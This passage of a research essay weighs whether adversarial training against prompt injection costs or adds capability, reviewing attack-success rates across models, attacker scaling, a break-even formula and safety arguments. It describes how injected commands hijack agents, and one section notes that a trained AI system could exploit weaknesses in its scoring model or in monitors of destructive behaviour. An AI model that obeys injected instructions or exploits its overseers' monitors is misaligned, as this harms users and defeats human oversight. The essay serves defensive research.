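Two competitions run by the security company Gray Swan have since tested more capable models against human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break the rules of simulated jobs. More capable models, as measured by GPQA, tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

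*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models, as measured by GPQA scores, tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.74 and 0.29.

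Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more for robustness than its raw capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Google had used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5, so such training doesn't guarantee strong robustness.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten newer models on faults that no adversary had optimised. They altered the material an agent works from, such as its instructions or tool descriptions, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors. Each task remained solvable. The table shows results for five of the models on two sets of 25 tasks.

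| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, with faults | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

The three most capable of the ten models, as ranked by an independent index, lost on average less than half as large a share of their score as the other seven. The overall relationship between capability and score loss was again not statistically significant. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on that index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4% of its clean score and the other 47%.

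Studies may disagree partly because they use different attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. Newer models will therefore look increasingly robust against a fixed attacker, but that advantage could disappear when attackers get access to equally capable models.

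Capability can also make an attack easier. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that Gemini versions with better instruction-following were sometimes easier to attack. An injected command is an instruction, and a model has to be competent to carry it out. Some of the attacks in the paper failed only because the model sent a placeholder instead of the private data the attacker wanted. A weak model can therefore look secure, and ordinary training that removes the weakness would raise the attack success rate.

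### Model size with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of model size from that of adversarial training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then attacked them by adding text to the input.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one over 50 times smaller. Size made no difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words.

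Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more total computing power, because each round used more. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attacker put the added text in a slightly different place, though no model did so reliably when the text came at the start.

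Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or rose, which is encouraging but weak evidence about capability. At least a fifth of each round's examples were clean, so they acted as a retain set, and no control was trained on clean examples alone. The clean test also covered only the task the model was learning, so a spam filter that kept its accuracy may still have lost other abilities the language model had before.

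The study also compared how much computing power the attacker and the defender needed. For a model of any given size, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computing power. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computing power than attack if the trend continues. Because larger models need fewer adversarial examples, the training might also disturb their other abilities less, but this experiment didn't test that.

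### Why these comparisons don't measure the effect of training

Models from different developers differ in size, data, refusal training and other ways. Suppose adversarial training lowers every model's exam score by two points, and the developers with the strongest models use it most. The most robust models will then have the highest exam scores, even though the training lowered their scores. If the developers with weaker models use it most, robustness and exam scores will be negatively correlated even if the training doesn't lower scores at all.

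A measure can also mean different things within one model and across several. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with the Brier score, which researchers use to judge calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is the average of

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a),$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $a$ is its accuracy on answers given with that confidence. A lower score is better. The first part measures calibration, while the second mostly reflects how accurate the model is.

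A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of about 0.10. Differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison when two calibration methods are tested on the same model and its accuracy stays fixed. Across chat models, however, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

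A change in attack success after adversarial training can be good evidence about that training, but an equal gap between two companies' models is not. Comparisons across models do support the narrower conclusion that developers can't count on general progress to make models robust, so they still need adversarial training or some other defence.

### Three meanings of a net gain

People who call adversarial training a capability gain may mean that the model does better on ordinary inputs than before. Comparing scores from before and after training tests this directly, and such scores exist for the spam classifiers and for GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini's exam scores held steady, but its chat win rate fell. This standard is easy to meet, because the ordinary examples mixed into the training can produce the improvement.

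In a stricter sense, robustness training produces a capability gain only if the model does better on ordinary inputs than it would have after ordinary training with the same computing power. The experiment that added an adversary to BERT's pre-training is the best evidence of such a gain, since its control model trained for about as long. When people write the training examples, the comparison should use equal budgets instead of equal computing power, and an adversarial example can cost twice as much as an ordinary one. Frontier developers' published figures mostly compare new models with old ones, so they can't establish whether robustness training produced a gain in this sense.

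The remaining meaning is that the model gets more useful work done in conditions that include attacks. A model can achieve this while scoring worse on every clean test. Xu and colleagues' results show how, although they compare different models and involve faults rather than attacks. On clean APEX-Agents tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell so much more on tasks with faults that GPT-5.6 Sol would do better overall once about 7% of tasks contained one. The comparison used only 25 tasks, so the small difference in clean scores could be noise, which makes the 7% figure uncertain.

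### An illustrative break-even

The same calculation for an adversarially trained model needs its quality on clean tasks, its robustness, the frequency of attacks and the harm that a successful attack does. Let $c$ be the average value of a clean task, where 1 is a perfect result, and $r$ the chance of resisting an attack. A share $q$ of inputs carries an attack. A successful attack destroys the value of the task and does further harm $H$, measured in the same units. The average value per task is then

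$$V = c - q(1-r)(c+H).$$

The figures that Guo and colleagues reported for GPT-5-Mini can serve as an example. Its chat win rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66 with training, and its robustness to human attackers rose from 0.638 to 0.882. Setting the two values of $V$ equal gives the share of inputs that must carry an attack before the training pays:

$$q^* = \frac{0.71-0.66}{0.362\,(0.71+H) - 0.118\,(0.66+H)}.$$

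If an attack only spoils its task, $H$ is zero and the training is worthwhile once about 28% of inputs carry an attack. If each successful attack also does harm equal to ten times the value of a task, the threshold falls to about 2%.

This calculation treats the two models as if they did the same job, which the data don't fully support. A 71% win rate against an older model doesn't mean that the model succeeds at 71% of tasks. The calculation also assumes that adversarial training caused the whole five-point fall, that attackers target both versions equally often, that the model completes its task normally when it resists an attack, and that there are no other safeguards.

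The robustness figures matter even more. They come from tests in which people could keep revising their attacks. Single attempts succeeded far less often, 1.5% of the time before training and 0.4% after. The next table repeats the calculation with these single-attempt rates.

| Further harm from a successful attack | Break-even with persistent attackers | Break-even with single attempts |
|---|---|---|
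| None | 28% | Never |
| 10 times a task's value | 1.9% | 42% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The harm an attack can do therefore matters more than the tasks it spoils. For a chatbot that reads only its user's messages, the training might never be worthwhile on these figures. For an agent that can send money or private files, one attack in several thousand inputs could be enough to justify it. We can't get the value of $q$ from the competition results. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers unusually full knowledge of the agent's task, and they warn that their success rates are an upper bound and not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

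### Whether a small loss is worth accepting

Many developers would accept a slightly less capable agent in exchange for fewer disasters, and the lower rows of the table support that choice. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, expect developers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each safety feature. They want researchers to reduce the capability lost to such features so that more developers adopt them. They also argue that making attacks more expensive discourages attackers. In the calculation above, fewer attacks would lower $q$ only for the trained model and make the training worthwhile sooner.

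The best argument against counting robustness as a capability gain is that a loss of general capability affects every user on every task, while few users may ever face an attack. A developer could adversarially train only the version that handles untrusted material, or find a defence that reduces capability less. In one of Google's tests, a written warning in the prompt cut an attack's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, while the same kind of attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning. Combining the warning with adversarial training brought the rate down to 6.2%. However, such a warning may also stop an agent from sharing information when its user wants it to. The relevant measure is therefore how much more capability is lost when adversarial training is added to the best alternative set of defences.

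### Reliability as the safety benefit

Others argue that resistance to attack is valuable for safety whether or not it makes a model more useful. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even superhuman game-playing systems have proved highly vulnerable to adversaries. Worst-case robustness may therefore continue to lag behind average performance.

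Hendrycks and Mazeika connect this to the control of future systems. Developers may train one AI system to maximise the score given by a second model, which is meant to represent human values. If the scoring model has weaknesses, the system being trained may exploit them instead of doing what people want. Models that monitor other systems for destructive behaviour could be exploited in the same way. In both roles, a model that performs well on average but fails against a determined adversary is of little use.

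This is a strong case for hardening monitors and scoring models, but a weaker one for hardening every product. An agent that reliably follows its operator and ignores everyone else is still unsafe if the operator has harmful intentions. Partial robustness may also lead developers to trust a model too much. All 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, including the most robust, were vulnerable to some attacks.

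### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general capability that are a side effect of safety research. In their view, greater capability helps a model avoid accidents but also makes misuse or loss of control more dangerous. They therefore want safety research to improve safety relative to capability, and ask researchers to report a method's effect on both. Adversarial training meets this standard if it makes a model more robust and leaves its ordinary scores unchanged.

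A broader version of the argument also counts commercial usefulness. Companies can't safely give an agent access to email or bank accounts if strangers can hijack it. Google's researchers support this premise, writing that weak defences against prompt injection will limit where agents can work. Making agents robust opens up these uses, and the revenue can pay for more capable models. On this view, robustness research speeds up AI development even when scores on non-adversarial tests stay the same.

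Ren and colleagues describe a similar argument about self-driving cars, which companies would deploy more widely if they were more robust. They also give an opposing argument, that a person who becomes more resistant to poison doesn't become more intelligent. They regard both arguments as unreliable and rely on correlations instead. But their correlations can't answer this question either, because they show how existing models rank, not what companies would do with a more robust model.

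The best reply to the broader argument is that it would make almost all practical safety work count as capability research, since nearly any feature that makes a product safer also makes it easier to sell. Companies also release products that are still vulnerable. OpenAI's Atlas browser already had users when the company retrained its agent against newly found attacks, so that training mostly protected an existing product. The argument is most convincing when a developer would otherwise have held a product back.

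### Reusing attackers and training data

Robustness work could also raise capability by producing training data that can be reused. To train Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers built a large, varied collection of simulated conversations in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars, then added malicious instructions. Without those instructions, the conversations could be used to train an agent on ordinary tasks.

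A developer might also be able to reuse an attacking model, which already searches for inputs that another model handles badly, by rewarding it for writing solvable problems of the right difficulty instead. The experiments with generated puzzles suggest that a good supply of such problems can raise a model's scores on similar tasks.

Comparing a hardened model with its earlier version would miss this gain, since it would appear in whichever model later trained on the ordinary problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice also covers it, because they ask whether a method can be used to raise general capability. A developer could test for this gain by training one copy of a model on the reused conversations or problems, without attacks, training another on its usual data with the same amount of computing power, and comparing the two.

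Even if that test showed a clear gain, not all of it would be due to safety work. Developers already build simulated tasks to make agents more useful. Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable models make better attackers, so robustness research draws on capability research too. Only tools that developers would otherwise have built later or not at all should count as a side effect of making models robust.
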